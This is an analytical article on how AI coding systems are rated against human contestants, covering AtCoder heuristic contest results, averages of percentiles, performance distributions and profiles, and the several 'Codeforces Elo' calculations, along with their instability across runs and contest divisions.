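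The agent won AHC058 by less than 0.1%, scoring 848,373,282 to the best human's 847,674,723, according to Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)*. The fifth-best human was within 0.4%. A slight improvement to one of the human programs could have changed the winner. The result is good evidence that the agent could compete with the best people on this problem, but much weaker evidence that it was better than the runner-up.

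The number of attempts does not fully explain the win, because how a system uses them also matters. Wizwand also lists a result for the best of 25,600 programs from a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 9% less than the agent. In January 2026, after the contest, TTT-Discover used the same model and scored slightly more than the agent.

AHC058 was a four-hour contest, the format in which the agent had done best before. The task was to plan production by machines that can build other machines. The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected it to be hard for language models and was surprised by the agent's version of simulated annealing. But he thought people had still done better at the first stage, constructing a good initial plan. One contest can't show whether the agent would do as well on a different kind of problem or in a two-week contest.

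The agent's rating of 2592 after the win, equivalent to 66th place, also reflects its earlier contests. Unlike a percentile, a rank of 66th doesn't change when the list includes thousands of people who entered once and did badly. But the rating is now almost a year old, and the results behind it have been losing value since then under AtCoder's revised formula.

### Averaging percentiles instead of performances

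ALE-Bench combines a system's results and then finds where the combined score ranks among people's. Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) do the reverse in *LiveOIBench*, a benchmark of 403 problems from 72 contests in informatics olympiads, which are programming competitions for school students. For each contest with human results, they add up a model's points and find the percentage of contestants it beat, then average these percentages.

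GPT-5 had the highest average, 81.76%. It won gold medals in half the contests, where a gold medal usually means a place in the top 10%. The model had eight attempts at each problem, and only the highest-scoring one counted.

This method doesn't need anyone's long-term record. Each contest has its own set of entrants, so it doesn't matter that one person entered five contests and another 40. The method also limits the effect of outliers, because moving from the top 1% to first place adds less than one percentage point.

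In a field of 1,000, an average of percentiles treats coming first once and 500th once like coming 250th twice, while AtCoder's scale treats it like coming 22nd twice. Very good results are therefore hard to see in an average of percentiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, at its high reasoning setting, beat almost the same share of people on average (71.80% and 72.88%), but Gemini won gold in 32% of contests and GPT-OSS-120B in 50%.

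Percentiles also ignore how strong the contestants are, which varies greatly between olympiads. Zou and colleagues found Codeforces ratings for many of the contestants. The median rating was 1422 in a qualifying round of Russia's Open Olympiad and 2315 in one of the Japanese contests. Beating 80% of contestants is much easier in the first than in the second, but both results count equally in the average. AtCoder's performance values account for this difference.

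Ranking GPT-5 among humans by its 81.76% would require the same average for each human contestant, which nobody calculated. People have good and bad days, so few of them would beat 82% of the field on average over many contests, and GPT-5's score therefore doesn't mean "top 18% of humans". If skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between people's results in a contest, and both follow a bell curve, someone who beats 82% of the field on average is in about the top 6% by skill.

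The same problem affects the comparison with gold medalists. Zou and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 falls short of top contestants, who usually place above the 90th percentile, and they draw the gold-medal line at 90% on a chart of the models' averages. But a person can win a gold medal with one good contest, whereas GPT-5's 81.76% is an average that includes its worst contests. It would be fairer to compare that average with the averages of people who had won gold at least once, taken over all the contests they entered.

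## What the distribution of performances shows about breadth

A system with an average of 1520 could be fairly good at everything, or excellent at a few problems and mediocre at the rest. The performance distribution shows which, because it includes all 40 results and leaves out only which problem each one came from.

### Levels and cumulative curves

AtCoder divides its performance scale into eight levels, each with its own colour. These are o4-mini-high's results after four hours of refinement:

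| Level | Colour | Problems at this level | Share at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 400 | gray | 0 | 100% |
| 400–799 | brown | 1 | 100% |
| 800–1199 | green | 4 | 97.5% |
| 1200–1599 | cyan | 22 | 87.5% |
| 1600–1999 | blue | 7 | 32.5% |
| 2000–2399 | yellow | 4 | 15.0% |
| 2400–2799 | orange | 2 | 5.0% |
| 2800 and above | red | 0 | 0% |

Of the results, 87.5% reach 1200 and 32.5% reach 1600, so more than half fall between 1200 and 1599. Human contestants reach 1600 in 23.8% of their results on average and 2000 in 8.5%, according to Imajuku and colleagues.

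Plotting the share for every possible performance, not just the eight levels, gives a cumulative curve. With 40 problems, the curve starts at 100% and falls by 2.5 percentage points at each problem's result. It crosses 50% at the median. If no performance is negative, the area under the curve equals the average.

Very different curves can therefore have the same average. Here are three made-up systems that each average 1500 over ten problems:

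| | Steady | Split | Spiky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | ten of 1500 | five of 2100, five of 900 | one of 2850, nine of 1350 |
| 1200 or above | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 1600 or above | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 2400 or above | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Comparing the breadth of systems requires specifying a level of performance. The steady system has the most breadth in the sense that its ability is the same on every problem, but the split system reaches a performance of 1600 on half the problems, and the steady system never does.

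### When two curves cross

If one system's curve is never below another's, that system reaches any given level on at least as many problems. o4-mini-high's best result is higher than the best from either GPT-4.1 mini or DeepSeek-R1, its second-best is higher than either's second-best, and so on down to the 40th. It must therefore score higher than both on the average, the median and AtCoder's original rating formula, because each depends only on the sorted results and rises when all of them are higher.

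When two systems' curves cross, which system is ahead depends on the performance level at which they are compared. Two systems with equal averages must have crossing curves unless the curves are identical, since the areas under them are equal. The curves of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini, whose averages differ by three points, cross three times, near 1075, 1580 and 1770. GPT-4.1 mini reaches 800 on three more problems than DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 leads by three problems at 1200. GPT-4.1 mini leads by one problem at 1600, and DeepSeek-R1 is ahead again at 2000.

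The curves don't show whether two models do well on the same problems. GPT-4.1 mini reached 1600 on seven problems and DeepSeek-R1 on six, but only two problems, ahc003 and ahc028, were common to both.

### Performance profiles

Researchers who compare optimization software use a more general kind of curve, the *performance profile*, which Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced in 2002. It measures each program against the best result that any program in the comparison achieved on the same problem. For a program s and a factor τ of at least 1, the profile is

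ρₛ(τ) = (number of problems on which s costs at most τ times the lowest cost) / (number of problems)

Performance profiles originally compared programs by running time. At τ = 1, a program's profile gives the share of problems on which it was fastest or tied for fastest. At τ = 2, the profile gives the share on which the program took at most twice as long as the fastest one. For very large τ, it gives the share that the program solved at all.

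AtCoder's performances are already on a logarithmic scale, so it makes more sense to subtract them than to divide them. Here is how often each of three models came within a given distance of the best of the three:

| Model | Best or tied | Within 200 points | Within 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 72.5% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.5% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |

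o4-mini-high fell more than 400 points short of the best result only on ahc035, the seed-breeding problem that DeepSeek-R1 handled so well.

This kind of profile depends on which systems are compared. With all three models, DeepSeek-R1 is best or tied slightly more often than GPT-4.1 mini. Without o4-mini-high, GPT-4.1 mini is best or tied on 60% of problems and DeepSeek-R1 on 47.5%. The order reverses, even though neither model's programs changed, because o4-mini-high beat GPT-4.1 mini on most of the problems where GPT-4.1 mini beat DeepSeek-R1.

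Shares at AtCoder's levels avoid this weakness because they compare every system with fixed values from the original contests. Adding a new model to the table therefore doesn't change the other rows.

### o4-mini-high and people with similar ratings

Imajuku and colleagues use level shares to ask whether o4-mini-high, with its rating of 2104, really performs like a person with that rating. They compare it with the 56 people rated 2050 to 2150:

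| Level | o4-mini-high | People rated 2050–2150 | People whose share is closest to o4-mini-high's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 or above | 5.0% | 4.0% | rated 2100–2200 (5.8%) |
| 2000 or above | 15.0% | 22.5% | rated 1850–1950 (14.7%) |
| 1600 or above | 32.5% | 56.2% | rated 1600–1700 (33.9%) |

The model reaches 2400 about as often as these people do, but it reaches 1600 much less often. Its share of results at 2400 or above resembles that of someone rated about 2100, but its share at 1600 or above resembles that of someone rated about 1650. Imajuku and colleagues take this as a sign of a large gap between the model's strengths and weaknesses.

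The evidence is much stronger at 1600 than at 2400. A contestant with a 56.2% chance of reaching 1600 on each problem would have well under a 1% chance of doing so on 13 or fewer of 40 problems. The model's 5.0% at 2400 comes from just two problems, ahc006 and ahc020. A contestant with a 4.0% chance of reaching 2400 on each problem would do so at least twice in 40 problems about half the time. A 95% confidence interval for the model's true share at 2400 runs from about 1% to 17%, which includes the shares for people rated from about 1750 to 2400. The human figure is much more precise because it is based on about 1,500 results from 56 people.

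The model's larger number of attempts doesn't explain its shortfall at 1600. Attempting 40 problems raises its rating, but doesn't systematically raise or lower the percentage of its results that reach 1600. Lowering its rating to about 1980 would allow for the extra attempts, but people rated 1950 to 2050 still reached 1600 more often than the model did, in 52.1% of their results.

However, "weaknesses" may be too strong a word for what o4-mini-high lacks. It usually writes a respectable program but seldom a very good one. It had no result below 791, while 1.2% of results from people with similar ratings were below 400.

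The other models show that the pattern varies. This table gives the group of people whose share at each level is closest to the model's:

| Model | Rating | Match at 1600 | Match at 2000 | Match at 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 2104 | 1600–1700 | 1850–1950 | 2100–2200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1960 | 1500–1600 | 1650–1750 | 2100–2200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1891 | 1300–1400 | 1550–1650 | 1900–2000 |
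| GPT-4.1 mini | 1636 | 1350–1450 | 1350–1450 | below 1600 |

For the first three models, the matching rating rises by 500 points or more from left to right. GPT-4.1 mini, by contrast, has much the same distribution as a person rated about 1400. Its own rating is over 200 points higher, probably in large part because it attempted 40 problems, while people rated about 1400 had entered only about 13 contests. So a model's rating can be too high even when its results are no more uneven than a person's.

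The level boundaries also affect these comparisons. o4-mini-high had four results between 1552 and 1565, so lowering the boundary from 1600 to 1550 would raise its share of results above the boundary from 32.5% to 42.5%. The human shares would rise too, but nobody has published them for that boundary. Comparing full distributions would avoid the problem.

### Short and long contests

Much of o4-mini-high's unevenness comes from the difference between short and long contests:

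| | 23 short contests | 17 long contests |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 1677 | 1307 |
| 1200 or above | 91% | 82% |
| 1600 or above | 52% | 6% |
| 2000 or above | 26% | 0% |
| 2400 or above | 9% | 0% |

On short contests alone, the model's shares are close to those of people rated 2050 to 2150, or slightly better at the top. On long contests it reached 1600 only once, with a 1602 on ahc003. The comparison is rough because the human shares combine both formats, but people as a whole have almost exactly the same average performance in both.

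The models don't start out better at short contests. In the one-shot test, 22 models writing in C++ averaged 664 on short contests and 672 on long ones. The difference appears when they have four hours to improve their programs:

| Model | Short, one-shot | Short, refined | Long, one-shot | Long, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 866 | 1677 | 808 | 1307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 938 | 1389 | 688 | 1301 |
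| GPT-4.1 mini | 779 | 1293 | 755 | 1114 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 713 | 1268 | 822 | 1155 |

Refinement added 811 points to o4-mini-high's average on short contests and 499 on long ones. GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1 also gained more on the short contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, but its two programs that ran over the time limit were both for short contests, and without them its average on those contests would be about 1520.

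Imajuku and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of programs a model can test, which is a bigger advantage in a short contest. In a two-week contest, people have time to work out more sophisticated solutions, which were harder for the models to match. But the models had only four hours for the long problems too, so we can't tell from these results how much of the shortfall was due to lack of time.

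#### ALE-Agent's wider gap

Sakana AI's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, became more uneven as its designers improved it. These are its averages on the ten lite problems, five of each format, with o4-mini-high's for comparison:

| System | Short | Long | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 1121 | 1213 | −92 |
| With expert advice | 1448 | 1079 | 369 |
| With advice and 30 variants per step | 2285 | 1474 | 811 |
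| o4-mini-high | 1449 | 1373 | 76 |

The full agent's worst result on a short problem, 1965, is higher than its best on a long one, 1740. If format made no difference, the chance that all five short results would beat all five long ones would be 1 in 252.

The full agent's specialization does not show in its overall distribution of performances. It reached 1600 on 70% of the problems and 2000 on 30%. People rated 2200 to 2300, a range that includes the agent's own rating of 2222, reached those levels in 66.9% and 36.5% of their results. Because a specialist's distribution can resemble a person's, the results also need to be split by problem type.

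With five problems per format, a single problem can also change an average a lot. *KAPSO* (2026) warns that ALE-Agent's very high result on ahc039 does not carry over to similar short contests. Without that problem, ALE-Agent's short average falls from 2285 to 2136, still 662 points above the long average. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), a simple sampling method called SCS beat ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate system that evolves programs, on eight of the ten lite problems, but its poor result on ahc039 did the most to lower its average.

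### Simulated annealing and problem types

All six of o4-mini-high's results above 2000 came from short contests that suit simulated annealing. This search method makes small changes to a solution and accepts some that make it worse, mostly early in the search.

For the food-delivery problem, a small change might swap one order for another or move a stop to a different point on the route. The general method is the same for every problem, but programs differ in how they represent a solution, which changes they try and how quickly they can calculate the effects. A system can improve all three by testing many versions of its program. The other models' results above 2000 also came mostly from such problems.

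ALE-Agent's design encouraged this strength. Two of the four prompts that suggest improvements are about simulated annealing, one on how to represent a solution and the other on which changes to try. The agent's result of 2880 on ahc039 came from a program that uses this method.

A short contest is no guarantee of a good result. o4-mini-high scored below 1400 on eight of the 23, and its worst result of all, 791, was on a short problem, ahc009. Nor does the subject of a problem say much. A poster by Imajuku and colleagues names the type of nine contests, which can be matched with the results:

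| Type | Contest | Format | o4-mini-high | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | ahc020 | short | 2545 | 1726 | 1395 |
| Partitioning | ahc039 | short | 1686 | 1658 | 983 |
| Scheduling | future-contest-2022-qual | long | 1552 | 1530 | 1518 |
| Packing | ahc040 | long | 1383 | 1477 | 1113 |
| Routing | ahc027 | long | 1358 | 557 | 1074 |
| Game | ahc015 | short | 1317 | 1142 | 1237 |
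| Puzzle | ahc019 | long | 1256 | 1009 | 893 |
| Network | ahc007 | short | 1249 | 854 | 1021 |
| Planning | ahc033 | long | 959 | 848 | 959 |

Each row is a single run on a single problem, so the rows are only weak evidence that o4-mini-high is good at covering problems and bad at planning. The food delivery problem, ahc006, is also a routing problem, and o4-mini-high scored 2472 on it, over 1,100 points more than on ahc027. A useful breakdown by type would need several problems of each type, which is hard to get from 40 problems divided among nine types.

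### Newer systems

On short contests, AI systems now compete with the best people. ALE-Agent won AHC058 live, and *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports another strong result, on ahc039. Agents running Claude Opus 5 worked on that problem in 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each, and the group instructed to prefer bold changes over safe ones outscored the program that won the human contest. ALE-Bench would give that group the winner's performance, which is higher than the 2880 for fifth place. However, the agents had up to seven and a half hours, while the people had four.

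The agents' instructions greatly affected their scores. In ten runs of each kind, every agent with the bold instructions scored higher than every agent with the cautious ones. A performance distribution therefore describes a model together with its instructions and budget. Sakana AI's leaderboard accounts for the budget by testing models at five levels of refinement, from one round to 16.

The best recent evidence on long contests comes from Liu, Mang and colleagues' *When Agents Slow Down* (2026). They gave agents using GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 several days on AHC014, a two-week contest, and compared each agent's best solution so far with those of the top 50 human finishers at the same point. The agents improved quickly but levelled off within a day. The humans kept improving, and the top ten eventually overtook both agents.

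Lack of time was therefore not the only reason the earlier models did poorly on long contests. But the standard of comparison has risen a lot. On the same problem, o4-mini-high scored 1053, below the human average, while the new agents were ahead of the ten best people for part of the contest.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with four agents on AHC031, AHC038 and AHC040. AHC031 deserves less weight because, when they rescored the human programs with their own software, the top ten finishers beat the rest of the top 50 in only 69% of comparisons, below the 90% they required elsewhere.

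The choice of people also exaggerates the contrast. Liu and colleagues picked contestants by their final places, which favours those who improved late. Someone who led for a week and then stalled could have dropped out of the top ten. The agents were not selected this way. The comparison shows that the best people can keep finding improvements for days, but not that a typical contestant does.

One possible explanation, which Liu and colleagues suggest but did not test directly, is that an agent settles on an approach early and then has trouble abandoning it. This fits their result on a packing puzzle from a different benchmark, where splitting a fixed budget of 100 million tokens among three separate runs worked better than one long run or ten short ones. Three runs give the agent three chances to start with a good idea, and each run still leaves time to develop it.

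The strongest agents thus still seem to do better on short contests than on long ones. But these studies cover only one to four contests each, so they can't show what share of a full problem set an agent would complete at each level. AtCoder's levels would also be less useful for such agents, since first and fifth place on ahc039 both fall in the red level.

### Breadth beyond AtCoder's contests

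A system that did equally well on all 40 problems would still show breadth only within one kind of work. Every AHC problem has a complete written statement and a program that scores any solution immediately, so a system can test a hundred versions in an afternoon. In many jobs, people first have to decide what to optimize, and nobody can score the result until months later.

Even among automatically scored tasks, performance on one is a limited guide to performance on another. Liang and colleagues tested another set of instructions, based on concern for others, on six coding tasks. Agents given these instructions tended to do better than agents without them at packing circles into a square, but much worse at the number puzzle 2048. Liu and colleagues ran their four agents on contest problems, other algorithmic puzzles, machine-learning research and code for graphics processors, and the agents'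 ranking changed substantially between fields.

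## Ratings fitted to all results at once

AI companies often report a "Codeforces Elo" for their models, named after a contest site that gives human competitors Elo-style ratings. The term covers several calculations. Unlike AtCoder's heuristic rating, none of them gives extra weight to a system's best results, so they help distinguish the faults of Elo-style scoring in general from those of AtCoder's formula.

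A Codeforces contest usually has six to nine problems, and a program either passes all the tests for a problem or fails. Contestants earn points for each problem they solve and lose some for slow or failed submissions. The contests range from Division 1, for people rated 1900 or higher, to Division 4, for beginners. After the contest, Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating, and a person with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it.

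### Three calculations with one name

*CodeElo* rates each contest separately. A model gets up to eight attempts at each problem, and its points give it a rank among the human contestants. This rank is then converted into a rating with an equation like AtCoder's performance equation, but with base 10 and without subtracting 0.5 from the rank. In a field of 1,000 people rated 1200, first place gives a rating of 2400. The final "Elo rating" is the plain average of these contest ratings, over 54 contests in the original test, so it is an average performance.

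*CodeElo* argues that averaging is more reliable than the way Codeforces rates people. In its simplified account, a person's rating moves halfway toward each new result, so the latest contest always has half the weight. The paper concludes that such a rating varies as much as a single result, but its own formula gives a third of that variance. The average over 54 contests is still much steadier. If single results have a standard deviation of 400 points, the standard deviation would be about 230 for the person's rating and about 54 for the average.

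OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) fits one rating to a model's ranks in all the test contests at once. For any given rating, the Elo formula gives the model's chance of finishing ahead of each human contestant. OpenAI chose the rating that made the observed ranks most likely, averaging so that larger contests did not count more. Its o3 model was rated 2724 over 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, with ten attempts per problem.

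The formula in OpenAI's paper is missing the "1 +" in the denominator, so it would give each of two equal players a 100% chance of beating the other. This is probably a misprint, because OpenAI checked that its method recovered the known ratings of human contestants.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) rates a model using the problems it solved or failed and their difficulty, not its rank. The model's rating is the one that best explains these successes and failures. With one attempt per problem, o4-mini-high's rating was 2116.

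The three also treat time differently. *CodeElo* assumes that a model submits its programs in the first minute. OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues leave speed out and estimate that assuming instant answers adds 200 to 300 points.

Extra attempts can add even more. In the same study, o4-mini at medium effort rose from 1793 with one attempt per problem to 2334 with ten. OpenAI reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and the ability to run code. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues plausibly attribute most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to running code. But the two figures come from different formulas and different contests, which may account for some of the gap.

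### Why only the number of solved problems counts

The formula in *LiveCodeBench Pro* appears to reward a system for solving hard problems. On a fixed problem set, it doesn't.

Let d_i be the difficulty of problem i, and let y_i be 1 if the system solved it and 0 if not. Under the Elo model, a system with rating r solves the problem with probability

π_i(r) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d_i − r) / 400))

The fitted rating is the value of r that maximizes

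L(r) = Σ [y_i ln π_i(r) + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − π_i(r))] − (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the observed results. The last term is a *prior*, an assumption that the rating is probably near some value μ, with a spread of σ. The prior keeps the rating finite when a system solves every problem or none.

To find the maximum, take the derivative. The slope of π_i(r) is (ln 10 / 400) π_i(r)(1 − π_i(r)), and most of the terms cancel:

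L′(r) = (ln 10 / 400) Σ (y_i − π_i(r)) − (r − μ) / σ²

Setting this to zero and rearranging gives

Σ y_i = Σ π_i(r) + (400 / ln 10) (r − μ) / σ²

The left side is the number of problems the system solved. The right side increases with the rating r and also depends on the difficulties and the prior, but not on which problems the system solved. Two systems that solve the same number of problems from a fixed set therefore get the same rating, and a system that solves more gets a higher one, so ratings rank systems in the same order as solve rates.

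Suppose a set has three problems, with difficulties of 800, 2000 and 3200. Without a prior, the formula gives these ratings:

| Problems solved | Fitted rating |
|---|---|
| only the 800 | 1400 |
| only the 2000 | 1400 |
| only the 3200 | 1400 |
| any two | 2600 |

Failing the easiest problem is as strong evidence against a system's ability as solving the hardest is for it. Under the Elo model, solving only the problem rated 3200 is exactly a million times less likely than solving only the one rated 800. This factor is the same whatever the system's rating, so it cannot favor a high rating over a low one. Solving only the hardest problem is a sign that a single number describes the system badly, but the rating does not show this.

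Real models produce such patterns. In a Division 1 contest in March 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved a problem of difficulty 2800 but failed one of difficulty 2000. If it had solved the easier problem and failed the harder one, the *LiveCodeBench Pro* formula would have given it the same rating.

Psychologists call the same equation the Rasch model and use it in scoring tests and questionnaires. In their tests too, a person's estimated ability depends only on the number of correct answers.

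#### A check against published ratings

Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, used this formula to rate six models on a fixed set of 81 Codeforces problems. Each model tried the problems on their own, with randomly chosen solved examples, and with solved examples that resembled the problem. These are some of their results, with the percentages converted into numbers of problems:

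| Model and condition | Easy (of 18) | Medium (of 31) | Hard (of 32) | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 412 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no examples | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 412 |
| GPT-4o, random examples | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 742 |
| GPT-4o, similar examples | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 742 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no examples | 11 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 983 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, similar examples | 9 | 7 | 0 | 16 | 1012 |
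| DeepSeek-R1, no examples | 18 | 25 | 7 | 50 | 2080 |
| DeepSeek-R1, similar examples | 18 | 26 | 8 | 52 | 2140 |

All 18 combinations of model and condition fit the pattern: equal totals have equal ratings, and higher totals have higher ones.

The average rating rose from 925 without examples to 1014 with similar ones. Baggio and colleagues take this as evidence that the examples helped models solve more problems and harder ones. The ratings can't show that the problems were harder, because they would have risen just as much if every additional solved problem had been easy. The breakdown by difficulty can support the claim, since similar examples added 12 solved problems across the six models, of which four were easy, seven medium and one hard.

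Zheng, Cheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that, when two models have identical pass rates, the formula gives a higher rating to the one that solved harder problems. This is possible only if the models faced different problems.

In their main table, Qwen-Max has a higher rating than Llama 4 Maverick, 821 to 634, although it solved fewer of the easy problems, 14.1% to 15.5%, and neither solved anything harder. By the derivation, the formula cannot produce that order with one fixed problem set and one prior. The ratings must therefore come from different results than the percentages, perhaps because the formula covers only the Codeforces problems in the benchmark.

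The fitted rating changes the distances between systems. In Baggio and colleagues' results, going from one solved problem to two adds 90 points, while going from 50 to 52 adds only 60. The rating also puts a model on a scale people recognize. But finding out whether a model can solve hard problems requires looking at its results on those problems.

The rank-based methods can reward difficulty, because harder problems usually earn more contest points and so improve a model's rank.

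### Fitting one rating to ranks

The same derivation works for ranks if we treat a contest as a set of separate games, one against each human contestant. OpenAI doesn't say how it calculated the likelihood of a ranking, but this is the simplest reading of its description. Without a prior, the fitted rating makes the expected share of opponents beaten, averaged over the contests, equal to the actual share.

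With a fixed set of contests, a system's rating therefore depends only on the mean share of opponents it beat. The ratings put systems in the same order as the average percentages in Zou and colleagues' olympiad benchmark. OpenAI found something similar in practice, with fitted ratings close to those it predicted from people's average solve rates.

Now take the earlier example of a system with 39 middle places and one first place. In each contest it faces 1,000 opponents rated 1200. It beats half of them 39 times and all of them once, so the mean share is

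(39 × 0.5 + 1) / 40 = 0.5125

With AtCoder's base of 6, the fitted rating is

1200 + 400 × log₆(0.5125 / 0.4875) ≈ 1211

The win adds 11 points, compared with 42 for average performance and 737 for the AHC rating. With the usual base of 10, it adds 9 points. The system would lose about 0.02 points by coming second instead of first.

One excellent result can inflate an AHC rating so much because of AtCoder's top-heavy weights and its stand-ins, not because of the Elo model.

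An Elo model fitted to the head-to-head results between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the 40 ALE-Bench problems, with each tie counted as half a win, rates GPT-4.1 mini 44 points higher. However, GPT-4.1 mini's AHC rating is 255 points lower than DeepSeek-R1's.

#### One bad result at the top

A joint fit is also sensitive to outliers when a system is much stronger than its opponents. Suppose a system faces 1,000 opponents in each of 40 contests and comes second every time. Its fitted rating is 2742. If it instead finishes in the middle of the field in one contest, its rating drops to 2158.

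That single result lowers the fitted rating by 583 points. It would lower average performance by 36 points and the AHC rating by less than one. With 40 second places, the system loses 40 of its 40,000 games. The middle place raises the number of losses to 539, and one rating has to fit all of them.

But those 500 losses in one contest are not independent, because a program that runs slightly over the time limit loses to almost everyone at once. Counting the games separately makes the rating look far too precise. For a system in the middle of the field, 40,000 independent games would give a standard error of about 2 points. *CodeElo*, which compares whole contests, puts the uncertainty of its averages at around 50 points, even with 54 contests.

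This matters more as AI systems improve, because a failure changes a jointly fitted rating most when the system usually finishes near the top.

#### A rating that limits outliers

Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, designed a contest rating that avoids both problems. Their system, Elo-MMR, does not treat the comparisons within one contest as independent. It first turns each rank into a performance, as AtCoder does, and then combines the performances with a robust average, in which a result far from the others loses influence. In its simplest form, with no prior and equal weight for every contest, the rating is the value of s that satisfies

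Σ tanh((s − p_k) / c) = 0

Here p_k is the performance in contest k, and c depends on how much performances normally vary. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero but levels off at 1 and −1. If performances have a standard deviation of 400 points, c is about 441. A performance 1,500 points above the rating then pulls the rating up only about 5% more than a performance 800 points above it.

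With that value of c, one win among 39 performances of 1200 raises the rating by about 11 points, and one middle place among 39 second places lowers it by about 11. These effects hardly change if the outlier becomes more extreme.

Ebtekar and Liu prove a limit on how far a single contest can move a rating, and note that Codeforces' system has no such limit. They also show that contestants can never raise their rating by doing badly on purpose. These properties are useful for a contest site but may be less useful for a benchmark, since someone who plans to run a system unattended has good reason to let a complete failure count in full.

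### How unstable the ratings can be

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) investigated why published Codeforces ratings for the same model can differ so much. They point out that DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for DeepSeek-R1 and later reported 1530 for the same version.

They collected 79 contests held between February and September 2025 and kept the 37 whose problems they could check on their own computers. Codeforces keeps most of its tests secret, so they had language models write new ones, for a total of 13,691. They tested DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini, using eight contests in each experiment, two from each division. They rated every contest separately with *CodeElo*'s equation, so their findings apply to contest-by-contest ratings, not a single joint fit.

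These are the largest differences they found:

| What changed | Largest difference | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Order of failed and correct submissions | 394 | Qwen3 235B, one contest |
| Contest division | 1,122 | DeepSeek v3.1, 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4 |
| Repeated run, average of eight contests | 349 | MiniMax-M2, 1832 and 1483 |
| Repeated run, one contest | 1,348 | DeepSeek v3.1, one problem solved and none solved |

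All four figures are maximums, and typical differences were smaller. Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points over three runs. For DeepSeek v3.1, the order of submissions changed the rating by an average of 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 points with nine.

The 1,122-point difference between divisions is probably partly noise. According to *CodeElo*, most models' ratings have a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests. Even if the division made no difference, two averages of two contests each would typically differ by several hundred points. The 1,122-point difference is also the largest of 30 possible comparisons (five models times six pairs of divisions).

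Larger tests confirm, though, that a model's rating depends on the contest division. In *CodeElo*, o1-mini was rated 1906 over ten Division 3 contests and 1197 over eight combined Division 1 and 2 contests. The ten models that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues compared by division averaged 1456 in Division 3 and 1111 in the combined contests.

This has no simple correction, because the difference doesn't always go in the same direction. Kimi K2 scored 2389 in Division 1 and 1501 in Division 4. A company that reports a rating from one division may overstate or understate its model's performance.

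When a model solves very few problems, its rating can differ greatly between runs. The 1,348-point difference arose because DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in a Division 1 contest in one run and none in another. A change of that size moves an average of eight contests by 169 points, but an average of 54 contests by 25. Using more contests is therefore an effective remedy, as long as every model is rated on the same ones.

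*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of Nvidia models, describes equally wide swings. One model got a rating above 2600 in one contest and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems in eight attempts at each. The published score combines 51 contests.

The same report offers a neat solution to the problem of submission order. If k of a model's N programs for a problem are correct and it submits them in random order, the expected number of failures before the first success is

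(N − k) / (k + 1)

If three of eight programs are correct, submitting them in random order gives an average of 1.25 failures before the first success. At 50 points per failure, the model loses 62.5 points, regardless of the order the programs actually came in. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses expected penalties in a similar method on 40 contests.

Fitted ratings are also unstable when they are based on few problems. In Baggio and colleagues' tests, giving DeepSeek-R1 similar examples raised its number theory rating from 1604 to 2191 and lowered its data structures rating from 2063 to 1851, although it solved only two more of the 81 problems overall. One or two problems can move a subject rating by hundreds of points, so these ratings are less informative about a model's strengths than they seem.

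Zheng, Dong and colleagues advise against comparing Elo ratings alone across separate reports. They recommend a standard procedure in which researchers fix the contests and the order of submissions, run each model several times, and report all these settings. They also want researchers to look for other factors that could distort a comparison. The formula is one such factor, since the three methods can give a model different ratings for the same programs.

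They acknowledge that tests written by language models may miss rare errors, so some wrong programs could have passed and raised the ratings they report. This affects how high the ratings are more than how much they change between runs.

### When systems face different problems

A fitted rating is most useful when systems have not all attempted the same problems, because a plain solve rate then depends on both a system's ability and the difficulty of the problems it attempted.

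Zheng, Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with o4-mini-high's results on two types of problem:

| Type | Average difficulty | Solved | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pointers | 1777 | 75% | 1923 |
| Segment tree | 2629 | 37% | 2495 |

(Both are programming techniques. The first moves two markers through a list, and the second stores data so that a program can quickly answer questions about any part of it.)

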